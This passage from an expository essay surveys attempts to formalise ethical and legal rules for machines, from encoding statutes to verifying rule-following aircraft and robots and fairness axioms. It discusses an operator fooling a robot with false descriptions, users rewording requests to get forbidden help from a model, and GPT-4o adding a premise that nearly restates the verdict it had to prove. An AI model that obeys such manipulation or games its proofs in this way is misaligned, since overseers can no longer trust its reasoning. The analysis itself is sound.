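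The code also makes the duty depend on whether the system complies, while the Act makes it depend on what the provider has reason to think. A provider with good but misleading evidence of a fault therefore has a duty under the Act but not under the code. Lawniczak lists beliefs, exceptions, time limits and vague terms such as "strictly necessary" among the features of the Act still to be encoded. For vague terms, Lawniczak suggests fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Someone would still have to decide whether a police force's use of face recognition was necessary to degree 0.6 or 0.9.

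### "Do not harm a patient"

The AI Act at least defines many of its terms. A hospital that starts from "do not harm a patient" can quickly write the rule as Fh, but it must then define when h is true.

As an example, a patient has a hip operation that leaves a wound and several weeks of pain, after which she will probably walk again. One patient in a hundred dies from the operation.

| What "harm" means | May the surgeon operate? |
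|---|---|
| Any injury to the patient's body | No |
| The patient is worse off a week later than she was before | No |
| The patient will probably be worse off a year later than she would have been without the operation | Yes |
| The action carries more than a 0.5% risk of death | No |

A reasonable English speaker could mean any of these. The translator has to choose a period, a probability and something to compare the outcome with. One possible rule forbids an action a if

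P(injury within T | a) − P(injury within T | not a) > c,

where P is a probability, T is the period and c is the largest acceptable increase in risk. Every symbol in this formula is a decision that the English sentence left open.

The translator also has to decide how much behaviour counts as one action. Suppose a drug injures one patient in 1,000, withholding it injures nobody, and c is 1%. The rule then permits each dose. But if the hospital gives 2,000 doses a year, it should expect two injuries, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so the rule forbids the year's doses if they count as one action. The hospital has to say whether it is judging individual doses or the policy of giving them before anyone can prove anything about harm.

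### The same act in different words

A surgeon who opens a patient's chest is cutting the patient and may also be saving her life. If an ethical code forbids cutting people and requires saving them, the verdict depends on which description is entered by whoever translates the facts into formulas.

Kantian tests face the same problem, because someone has to put the maxim into words. Olson gives the example of Karli murdering Jan to get a job. If the description is "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is also true, the murder may come out permissible. Following FULL's own procedure shows why:

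1. Karli's maxim is to destroy this collection of cells in order to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely.
2. The cells appear only in the action, so the universal law mentions "some" cells. Everyone who wants a job over a rival destroys some collection of cells.
3. People can obey this law by chewing a salad.
4. The law therefore doesn't imply that anyone murders Karli, the contradiction disappears, and the maxim passes.

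Adding the general fact that destroying these cells kills Jan would let the program derive the more informative description. But the act would then have two true descriptions with opposite verdicts, and the designer would need a rule for combining them. Forbidding every act that has a forbidden description would make a code against cutting people rule out surgery, while permitting every act that has a permitted description would allow the murder again. The designer therefore has to decide which descriptions matter morally, which is much of what the ethical code was supposed to settle.

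When a machine has few possible actions, such as one that only controls sedation, the designer can avoid most of this problem by fixing the descriptions of those actions in advance. The problem becomes serious when a machine can do many things and other people choose the words used to describe them.

### Facts from people who want something

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. A red tower belongs to somebody else. The robot refuses the command to knock it down, so the operator tells it to turn until it faces the tower and then go straight. It obeys and destroys the tower, because nobody has given it the general fact that driving into a tower knocks it over.

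The programmer can add that fact, but the red tower might also stand behind another tower, or fall when its neighbour does. If the robot can throw or repaint things, the list of facts gets longer. Even with a complete list, the robot might spend so long working out consequences that it never acts. The difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without considering all of them is what philosophers and AI researchers call the frame problem.

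The operator then misdescribes the situation. He says the tower is green, and the robot believes him over its own camera. After the designers correct this, he claims that the owner gave him the red tower, and the robot destroys it again. So they build a robot that believes nothing an operator says after giving a forbidden order. This stops him, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest user who has merely confused two towers, because it won't accept an explanation.

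Briggs concludes that such a robot needs to work out what people believe and intend. The thought experiment shows that a perfect reasoner with a one-line ethical code can still do the wrong thing repeatedly, though it doesn't show how often anyone would try these tricks. In a hospital, someone might say "the doctor has already approved it" instead of "the owner gave me the tower".

### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

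If translation involves this many choices, people who translate the same rule independently should write different programs. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this with a speed limit, which looks like one of the easiest laws to automate. Speeding is a strict liability offence, as a post on the blog Practical Ethics explains, so a driver's reasons don't affect guilt.

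Four academics gave 52 programmers the speeds recorded by a commuter's car and the route's speed limits, and asked them to write software that issued tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks. One group implemented the letter of the law, another implemented its intent, and a third worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

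Shay and colleagues found that student programmers' code, applied to the same drive, issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The students had to decide whether a series of readings above the limit was one offence or many, and whether to allow a margin. Police officers usually tolerate five or ten miles per hour over the limit, but the written limit does not include this margin. If a car recorded its speed once a second and spent ten minutes slightly above the limit, one program would issue 600 tickets, another would issue one, and a program with a margin would issue none.

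Police officers had never needed a rule for counting offences second by second, because an officer with a speed gun doesn't take 600 readings of one car. Automated enforcement did need one, and because the law didn't provide it, the students who wrote the programs chose their own. Shay and colleagues recommend a detailed specification and rigorous testing. That would make the programs more alike, but whoever wrote the specification would then be making the choices, and should have the authority to do so.

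### Three lawyers' versions of copyright law

Unlike the students, the three research assistants in *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) had legal training, so they might be expected to agree more. They encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a language based on defeasible deontic logic. They had already worked together on a larger encoding project, and each had up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks.

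In the first week they worked alone on the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news. In the second week they encoded different sections, after a two-hour meeting to agree on the basic terms, called atoms. An atom is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the work is a computer program". Witt and colleagues measured the similarity of two people's encodings as

2 × (number of shared items) / (total number of items in both).

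They also cleaned up the files by standardising names and tenses and repairing rules that wouldn't run, and then measured again. These are the averages over the three pairs of coders:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, before cleaning | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, before cleaning | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The large rise in shared atoms is not surprising, since all three coders had the same list in the second week. The rules are more informative, because most of them still differed even with agreed terms and cleaned files. With only three coders, and different sections each week, the figures can't show how much the meeting helped in general.

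The percentages were low partly because the coders chose different levels of detail. For the research exception, one coder used a single atom for "research or study", while another used eight, which separated study from research and teaching from lecturing. The coders also differed in style. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two, and the measure counts these versions as different, which lowers the percentages even though both always give the same result.

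Other differences could change a verdict. The owner of copyright in a literary work "other than a computer program" has a certain exclusive right over commercial rental. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule that grants the right and a stronger rule that removes it for computer programs. Witt and colleagues treat both as technically sound. But by their account of the logic, a rule applies only when all its conditions have been established. So if nobody has recorded whether a work is a computer program, the first version gives the copyright owner no right, while the second does. Nobody seems to have asked either coder which default Parliament wanted, and the statute's wording doesn't settle it.

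A better measure of agreement would apply everyone's rules to the same cases and compare the verdicts. In the method described in *Explainability by design* (2025), coders start from a piece of legal text and check their rules against a set of scenarios. This would catch the computer program problem if the scenarios included one with a missing fact.

### Who can check a translation

Coders who agree with each other could still be wrong. Australian courts read a statute in light of its context and purpose, and sometimes depart from its grammatical meaning. Lawyers and programmers used to treat encoding as largely literal, but Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded an Australian statute on financial products, describe a shift towards interpreting the law. Witt and colleagues therefore recommend a separate legal review after the technical one. They also admit that no review can resolve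 every difficulty in advance, because some depend on facts that aren't known until a case arises.

The reviewer has to understand both the law and the code, and few people do. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos raise this problem for European data protection law, where legal experts need to validate the formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. A lawyer who can't read ∀ and → has to rely on a programmer's explanation, which may be more faithful to the law than the formula is.

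Witt and colleagues' coders put an asterisk in the description of any atom that needed human interpretation. A hospital could do the same with "harm". A nurse would then enter whether the patient is being harmed, and the program would use that answer instead of a definition that somebody wrote without seeing the patient. However, the proof would no longer cover whether the patient is being harmed, which is the part of the decision people most wanted it to cover.

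### Language models as reasoners

Language models might avoid the notation altogether by reasoning about duties in English. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on this. One set of 640 problems asked whether a single sentence about a duty or permission implied another. A second set of 480 problems had two premises, such as "All first-year students are required to submit assignments" and "Mia is not required to submit assignments". GPT-4o did best overall:

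| GPT-4o's accuracy | Instructions only | With a worked example of each pattern | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One premise | 84.2% | 97.0% | 85.3% |
| Two premises | 78.3% | 92.3% | 85.9% |

Ozeki and colleagues warn that the gain from worked examples may come from matching surface patterns. GPT-4o also did worse when the sentences contradicted common sense, although content doesn't affect whether an inference is logically valid. With one premise and no examples, it got 94% right when the content was plausible, 87% when it used made-up words, and 72% when it was implausible, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Hospital rules are sometimes surprising too, so a model with this weakness is most likely to fail where staff can't rely on their own expectations to notice the error.

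Negation caused many of the errors with two premises. The premises "If Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student" don't imply that she has no duty to submit them, since another rule may require it. A robot that made this mistake would treat a duty as cancelled as soon as one of the reasons for it no longer applied.

Some of the marked errors are debatable. Most models had trouble inferring permission from obligation, which standard deontic logic (SDL) allows. In one problem, they had to decide whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o answered no, because "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional. The answer key has yes, but GPT-4o seems to be right in ordinary English, and the mistake was to translate "permitted" as "can choose to". The models also tended to accept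 that "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie". This inference, known as Ross's paradox, is valid in SDL, but the answer key has no because people find it absurd, so a model that followed SDL perfectly would lose marks.

### Language models as translators

A model can also do the translating and leave the reasoning to a prover. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, built a system of this kind using LogiKEy, the method for running many logics in Isabelle. They tested it on 103 cases, 47 of which involve patterns typical of reasoning in bioethics. Each case has premises, a conclusion, and an explanation of how one leads to the other. The system works as follows:

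1. A language model translates everything into a chosen logic and sketches a proof.
2. Isabelle checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict each other.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the model sees which step failed and revises the explanation. It can do this up to three times.

Farjami and colleagues compared GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model in four logics: first-order logic, SDL, system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. GPT-4o with SDL did best, completing 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). First-order logic did worst overall because it has no built-in laws of duty, so the model has to supply them as extra premises. It was, however, the best of the four for common-sense reasoning. The models made more notation errors in the two logics with conditional duties, which is a problem for designers who choose one of those logics to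 handle broken duties.

The success rate counts completed proofs, including those that succeed because the model added a premise they needed. In one case, the task is to prove that you ought to give a simple, life-saving treatment to a patient who refuses it while severely confused by a fever. According to the explanation, the refusal isn't autonomous, so the reason against treatment no longer counts and the reason for it remains. Isabelle couldn't derive a duty to treat from this. GPT-4o, working in SDL, then added the premise that when the benefit is the primary consideration and the opposing reason is undercut, "you ought to give the treatment".

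That principle may be sensible, but it nearly restates the conclusion. The model was given the verdict it had to reach and added the moral premise it needed. Isabelle can confirm that the verdict follows from the new premise, but not that a doctor would accept the premise. A hospital could guard against this by having a person approve every added premise, and by having the system try to prove the opposite verdict from the same facts. If the system proved both verdicts, the hospital couldn't use the proofs to decide what to do.

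Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, which newer ones have surpassed, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models make logical errors. But better models won't remove the problem of added premises, because they should be better at finding a premise that completes the proof and making it sound reasonable.

### Principles in plain English

The largest developers of language models mostly write their principles in prose instead of formalising them, and train their models to follow them. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules and explains the reasons for its guidance. The constitution also lists a few hard constraints that Claude should never break, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users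 can change many of the defaults but not the limits that developers set, and developers can't override OpenAI's most basic rules.

Some of this is familiar from deontic logic. A ranking of instructions plays the same role as the priorities between defeasible rules, and a hard constraint is a prohibition that no other rule defeats. The developers have kept this structure but left the terms in English.

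Prose has an advantage over formulas with the description problem. A language model trained on a great deal of text about surgeons and murderers doesn't need a special axiom to tell an operation from an assault. It can also identify "destroying a collection of cells" as an odd way to describe what happened to Jan. Bringsjord and colleagues could not have relied on such a model in 2006, but its abilities weaken their case for formalising a whole ethical code.

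But the model makes its interpretation anew in every conversation, and nobody can inspect it in advance. Two requests that differ only in wording may get different answers, and a user who wants forbidden help can look for a description that the model doesn't recognise, much as Briggs's operator did. Training and testing can make such failures rarer but can't prove that they won't happen, whereas a program can sometimes prove this for a formula. People can also find mistakes in a formula by reading it.

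Formalisation is therefore most useful for rules whose terms people can define without much argument, such as the four-hour limit on Anna's painkiller. A language model could translate the note "gave her a shot at nine" into the formula RecentInjection(anna). The nurse would confirm a plain-language version on a screen, and the prover would then apply the rule. If the model had matched the note to the wrong Anna, the nurse could notice before the robot reached the bed.

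## Holding a running machine to the rules

Engineers can prove in advance what a hospital robot may do, but the robot then has to follow those rules while working around people. Engineers can apply the rules in three ways. They can put them in the planner, the program that compares possible plans and picks one. They can add a filter between the planner and the motors that blocks or changes forbidden commands. Or they can use the rules in training, so that the robot learns to avoid breaking them.

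Suppose a robot that carries meals must never park its trolley in front of a fire exit:

| Where the rule acts | What engineers can guarantee | What they assume about perception |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The robot picks the plan that breaks the rules least, among the plans it has | The robot correctly predicts where each plan would leave the trolley |
| Filter | The motors never receive a command that the filter classifies as forbidden | The filter recognises a fire exit when the robot is about to stop at one |
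| Training | Usually only that the robot blocks exits less often | Real exits look like the ones in training |

All three fail if the exit is misidentified as a wall in the camera image. A filter depends least on accurate perception because it only has to judge the next action correctly, while a planner has to predict the outcome of a whole plan.

### Choosing the least bad landing

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, put the rules in the software that chooses between plans. In their example, a BDI agent, a program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, makes the high-level decisions for an unmanned aircraft. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the designers assume the agent behaves ethically in normal circumstances because they have already tested or verified its ordinary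 plans. When something unexpected happens, a separate planning system proposes new plans and labels each with the principles it might break. The agent then picks the least bad plan.

In a forerunner of the 2016 article, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, work through a case in which the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. Each principle has a rank, and a higher number means that breaking it is worse:

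| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the rule against flying below 500 feet (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

The agent compares the worst breach in each plan. The worst breach for the field with people is a 5, so the agent rules it out. The other two sites tie at 4, so the agent compares their next worst breaches. These are a 2 for the road and a 3 for the field with power lines, so the aircraft lands on the road.

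To confirm that the agent always chooses this way, the researchers used a model checker, a program that checks whether any state a system can reach violates a stated property. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) retells the landing case with a fourth site, an empty field where landing breaks no principle. The model checker checked all 15 combinations of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available.

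The forerunner reports one check in more detail. Another aircraft approaches head-on, and the Rules of the Air require a right turn. The agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming, and the agent has no ordinary plans left. The planning system suggests three more:

- turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2)
- make an emergency landing, which breaks the 500-foot rule (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) and an aircraft (4)
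- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (4)

The agent turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the agent returns to base, which works. The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail. It then tested four formulas, such as

□(B concern(φ<sub>3</sub>) → B others_violate(φ<sub>3</sub>, φ<sub>4</sub>)).

Here □ means "always", B means "the agent believes that", φ<sub>3</sub> is the principle about objects on the ground, and φ<sub>4</sub> is the one about aircraft. Whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes that every untried plan risks hitting either something on the ground or an aircraft. Checking each formula took 21 to 25 seconds and involved 54 states.

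These four formulas can all be true even when the agent chooses the wrong plan. Suppose that after the left turn failed, the agent made an emergency landing without trying to return to base. Landing would be the worse choice, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft and landing breaks two more principles. But all four formulas would still be true, since the untried plan also risks the worst breach. Dennis and colleagues say that further formulas of this kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan, and their 2016 article reports such a proof.

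### What the proof covers

The 2016 result is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the camera mistakes a field full of people for an empty one, the aircraft will land on them, and every formula will still be true. In another example, from *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a model checker can prove that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property without reaching the goal.

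The proof also assumes that the planning system labels its plans correctly. In the earlier work, the researchers wrote the plans and labels by hand for each case, so they didn't test whether a real planner could identify which fields have power lines.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes checking every possible execution of the program itself. Many model checkers instead examine a simplified model of a system, which may differ from the software. The agents in these studies run on a framework that allows this kind of checking, and engineers do it before the machine operates, so it doesn't slow the machine down. No method can do this for every program, but it works here because the agent is small and its engineers wrote it with checking in mind. Engineers can then concentrate their testing on the camera and the planner.

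One weakness of the ranking is that it reflects only whether a plan breaks a principle, not how badly. Landing on one person and landing on a crowd both break the principle about people. If hitting the one person would also damage the aircraft, the agent would choose the crowd. The model checker would report no error, because the agent would be following its ranking.

### A correct program with the wrong values

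The forerunner contains an example of how a ranking can go wrong. An aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. In the text, hitting the manned aircraft ranks as worst, and the agent turns left. But the code printed in the paper reverses the ranks, so that damage to the agent's own aircraft is worst. An agent using those ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. The reversal is probably a misprint, but a proof that the agent follows its ranking would be equally valid for the reversed ranking.

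Dennis and Fisher ran into a similar problem with a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect. If there was a fire at night, the home was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. The developers assigned a value of −1 to the lights being on, because they use electricity, and +10 to people being safe. But the doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the program classified the lights as a bad means and ruled out the evacuation. Raising the value of safety to a million would have made no difference, because this condition doesn't weigh the good effect against the bad one.

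The researchers who built the original system couldn't agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect. They describe the case because some researchers think a machine's values are correct if the people affected have approved them. Most people who read this model would have approved it, since each line looks sensible.

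Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend two kinds of check, which software engineers call verification and validation. The first confirms that the program applies its ethical theory correctly. The second runs scenarios with a known right answer, such as "evacuate whenever there is a fire, by day or night". If a machine learns its users' values over time, it could repeat the scenarios after each change and report any surprising answer. Scenarios only work as tests when people agree on the right answer, as they do about evacuating a burning house.

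### Supervising a program that has learned

A program that has learned from experience may have no readable list of plans and principles, but engineers can put a filter after it and verify only the filter. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that can step into the path of a person who is walking towards danger. A planner suggests points where the robot could intercept the person, a simulator predicts the outcomes, and a small governor ranks the options by Asimov's laws. The researchers used a model checker to verify the governor on every combination of rankings for two or three options. The governor chose an option that broke the third law only when all the others broke the first or second. This result doesn't depend on how the planner or the simulator works, so engineers could replace either with a neural network and keep the proof, although the predictions might get worse.

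Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori built a supervisor of this kind with defeasible deontic logic and tried it on a program that had learned to play Pac-Man. One norm forbade eating ghosts. The supervisor removes moves that break the norm, and the learned program picks the best of those that remain. Eating ghosts earns points, so the loss from following the norm can be measured in the score.

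A filter that considers one move at a time can also act too late. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with an edible ghost ahead and a dangerous one behind, the supervisor stops him from eating the ghost ahead, and the one behind catches him. A planner that looked ten moves ahead would have kept him out of the corridor. A program trained with the supervisor switched on might also learn to avoid such corridors, because it would keep losing there.

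Sometimes every available action breaks a rule, and a filter that can only block actions blocks them all. The filter then needs a ranking of breaches, like the one for the aircraft, or a fallback the designer approved in advance.

Recent work has tried to automate more of the checking. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) automatically construct a simplified model of a system from its obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then use a model checker to analyse its behaviour over time. Their experiments tested whether the computation was feasible. The method still depends on someone classifying the actions correctly.

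### What one number in a rule can cost

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Intel's proposal for how self-driving cars should behave in traffic. It requires a car to follow at a distance that would prevent it from hitting the car in front in the worst case the rule allows for. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating for its whole reaction time and then brakes at an assumed minimum rate.

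If both cars start at speed v, the required gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B).

Here ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, b is its assumed braking, and B is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

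Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second reaction time, so it travels 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before it starts braking. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 80.1 metres to stop. The front car needs 56.25 metres to stop, so the gap must be 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 metres.

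The gap limits how many cars can use a lane. At 30 m/s, 108 kilometres of traffic pass a given point in an hour, and each car takes up its own length, say 5 metres, plus the gap:

| Assumed braking of the rear car | Required gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 19 m | 4,490 |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |
| 4 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |

Changing the assumption from 6 to 4 m/s² therefore cuts the lane's capacity at this speed by nearly half, although the wording of the rule, "keep enough distance to stop", stays the same. Other drivers would also move into a 79-metre gap, and the car would have to drop back again each time.

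Assuming stronger braking has a drawback too. Suppose the designer assumes 6 m/s², but on a wet road the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The car keeps the 39-metre gap, and in the worst case it hits the stopped car in front at about 18 m/s, or 64 km/h. The proof of safety is still valid, but one of its premises is false on that road. A designer could have the car estimate its grip and adjust the gap, which would save road capacity on dry days but make the proof depend on another sensor.

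Parts of RSS would be unacceptable even with perfect distances. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated some of it into Horty's logic of what agents ought to do. RSS obliges a car to avoid aggressive driving but permits it to drive assertively. The translation showed that a car could follow these rules and still facilitate an accident. It is much better to find such a flaw before cars drive by the rules, which is a good argument for formalising traffic rules even if no car ever runs a theorem prover.

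Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also built a model checker for this logic and tried it on a highway driving controller. An agent's duties in Horty's logic depend on the values the designer gives to outcomes, so the checker can show the designer which duties follow from those values, including unintended ones. The logic also covers duties that carry over from one time to the next. For example, if someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today, they ought to go tomorrow. A filter that judged each day separately would miss tomorrow's duty, because staying at home today breaks no duty.

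### Rules that allow for degrees

Under a yes-or-no rule, a 38-metre gap is as much a breach of a 39-metre minimum as a 5-metre gap. In May 2026, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, proposed a filter that measures how badly an action breaks each rule. A function φ<sub>i</sub> is zero or positive if the action satisfies rule i, and negative if the action breaks it. The total violation is

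Ψ = Σ α<sub>i</sub> max(0, −φ<sub>i</sub>),

where α<sub>i</sub> is the importance of rule i. Complying generously with one rule therefore can't make up for breaking another. If the planner proposes the action u₀, the filter picks the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u).

The first term penalises large changes to the plan, and η determines how strongly the filter corrects breaches.

Batzorig and colleagues describe the correction as the smallest that restores acceptable behaviour, but the formula guarantees this only if η is large enough. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a speed limit of 1 m/s, and Ψ is the number of metres per second above the limit. If the planner proposes 2 m/s, the filter lowers this to 1.5 m/s with η = 1, which is still too fast, and to 1 m/s with η = 2. But if the planner proposes 3 m/s, the filter with η = 2 allows 2 m/s, and the breach grows as the proposed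 speed rises. A yes-or-no filter would hold the robot to 1 m/s in each of these cases.

The main test was a simulation in which four agents moved to random goals in a shared space, with a rule that no two should come too close. Batzorig and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each version of the filter:

| Filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
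| Each agent's own rules | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Also rules about pairs of agents | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Also a rule against group deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Filtering each agent separately barely helped, since an agent can follow all of its own rules and still cross another's path. The full filter prevented most near-collisions but lowered the task completion rate by about five percentage points. The simulation didn't include a yes-or-no filter, so it can't show that grading works better. Batzorig and colleagues say the next priority is to run comparisons with existing methods on physical robots.

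They also suggest a penalty for uncertainty, equal to a chosen weight times one minus the probability that a classifier gives to its most likely answer. If the classifier is split evenly between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", perhaps because an image is blurry, the penalty is 0.5 times the weight, and the robot becomes more cautious. But if the classifier is 99% sure that a child by the road is a letterbox, the penalty is only 0.01 times the weight, so it does little to guard against confident mistakes.

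Graded penalties suit rules for which a small breach is much less serious than a large one, such as keeping a distance or limiting how much personal data a robot stores. They work very badly for a rule against killing patients for their organs, because a large enough benefit elsewhere might outweigh the penalty. A designer can also combine a graded penalty with a yes-or-no limit. For example, a car could be forbidden to follow at less than 20 metres and given a graded penalty between 20 and 39 metres. It could then briefly accept a shorter gap when someone cuts in, but it could never tailgate.

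### Formal checks throughout training

Developers usually train a language model to be capable first and correct its behaviour later. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, October 2026) proposed using formally stated values from the start of training. A program would check candidate actions against a list of ethical properties, and developers would turn the results into training examples, feedback, or harder exercises. If the properties could not distinguish between two actions, the program would report this, and a human teacher could decide what to add.

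The checking works much like the aircraft's ranking. Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy, and the program compares two actions at the highest priority where they differ. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying doesn't, so the program ranks lying higher without anyone having to write an exception for attackers. The program also records that the lie broke the rule about truthfulness, which would help someone reviewing the decision.

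Some properties can be strict, which means the program rejects an action that violates one whenever another action doesn't. In the example list, non-discrimination is strict but protecting life is not, so if the only way to save someone's life involved discrimination, the program would let the person die. Drechsler and Plump present the list as an illustration and don't claim that its order is correct. But their example of a strict rule weighs discrimination against a minor inconvenience, which makes the strictness look harmless. Comparing the rule with every other property on the list would have revealed the problem.

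They have not tested the proposal in training, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would behave better. They wrote a small C program that compares actions, and in their examples they specify by hand which properties each action breaks. They also outline how to add rules about time, such as requiring human authorisation before any dangerous action. They consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model with current techniques.

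A wrong label could also do more lasting damage in training than in a filter. The C program relies on another part of the system to label persuasive messages as manipulative or not. Suppose that part regularly classifies flattery as honest advice. In a filter, engineers could correct the classifier, and the fix would apply to the next message. In training, the model would already have learned from thousands of approved examples of flattery, and the engineers might have to retrain it.

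## Stating fairness as axioms and measuring its price

Engineers can calculate how much a self-driving car's following distance reduces road capacity, but the answer holds for one rule at one speed. Researchers who study fairness have calculated the largest loss a rule can cause in any problem of a certain kind. They state fairness as axioms, which are requirements on a procedure. A few axioms can rule out every procedure but one.

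Suppose a hospital has ten hours of machine time to divide between two patients. Patient A gains 3 units of health per hour, and patient B gains 1. The hospital achieves the greatest possible total, 30 units, by giving A all ten hours and B none.

### Nash's four axioms

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked how two people should divide the gains from a bargain. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, apply his answer to anyone who has to share out scarce resources. It has four axioms:

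- *No waste.* No other division would make one person better off without making someone else worse off.
- *Symmetry.* Names don't matter. If two people swap places, their gains swap too.
- *Independence of scale.* Measuring one person's gains in different units doesn't change the division.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If the hospital loses some options that it wasn't going to choose, its choice stays the same.

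The first three are enough to settle the machine example:

1. Measure A's gains in units three times as large, so that A gains 1 unit per hour, like B. By independence of scale, the division of hours stays the same.
2. The two patients now have identical prospects, so by symmetry they get equal time.
3. The hospital must not waste any hours, so each patient gets five.
4. In the original units, A gains 15 and B gains 5.

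The fourth axiom matters when the options are asymmetric. If A's treatment stopped working after six hours, no choice of units would make the patients' prospects identical. But this only rules out divisions that give A more than six useful hours, which the hospital wasn't going to choose anyway, so the axiom requires it to still give each patient five hours.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms, provided the decision-maker can mix any two outcomes. The rule is to choose the division with the greatest product of gains. If A gets h hours, the product is 3h(10 − h), which is greatest when h is 5.

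Proportional fairness extends this rule to any number of people. If f<sub>j</sub> is person j's gain under the fair division and u<sub>j</sub> is the same person's gain under some other division, then

Σ (u<sub>j</sub> − f<sub>j</sub>)/f<sub>j</sub> ≤ 0.

The percentage changes in gains from switching to another division never add up to more than zero. If the hospital moved one hour from B to A, A's gain would rise by 20% and B's would fall by 20%. These changes add up to zero, so the switch would be no improvement by this standard.

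Under the axioms, the division depends only on gains. It would be the same if B had paid for the machine or had waited a year longer than A. Bertsimas and colleagues deliberately leave out cases in which people have prior claims, and point to Aristotle's principle of sharing in proportion to claims for those cases.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement

Nash's rule can leave someone worse off when her options improve. Suppose each of two other patients would gain 100 units if the hospital treated only that patient, and a shared schedule gives them 75 each. New equipment then allows a schedule that gives the first patient 100 and the second 70. If the hospital can mix schedules, the second patient can now get at least as much as before for any given gain to the first. Nash's rule still lowers her gain from 75 to 70, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75.

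In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity, an axiom that forbids this. If one person's greatest possible gain is unchanged, and the other can get at least as much as before at every level of the first person's gain, then the other must not end up with less. The only rule that satisfies both this axiom and Nash's first three gives each person the same fraction of their own greatest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Under this rule, both patients would gain about 77 with the new equipment.

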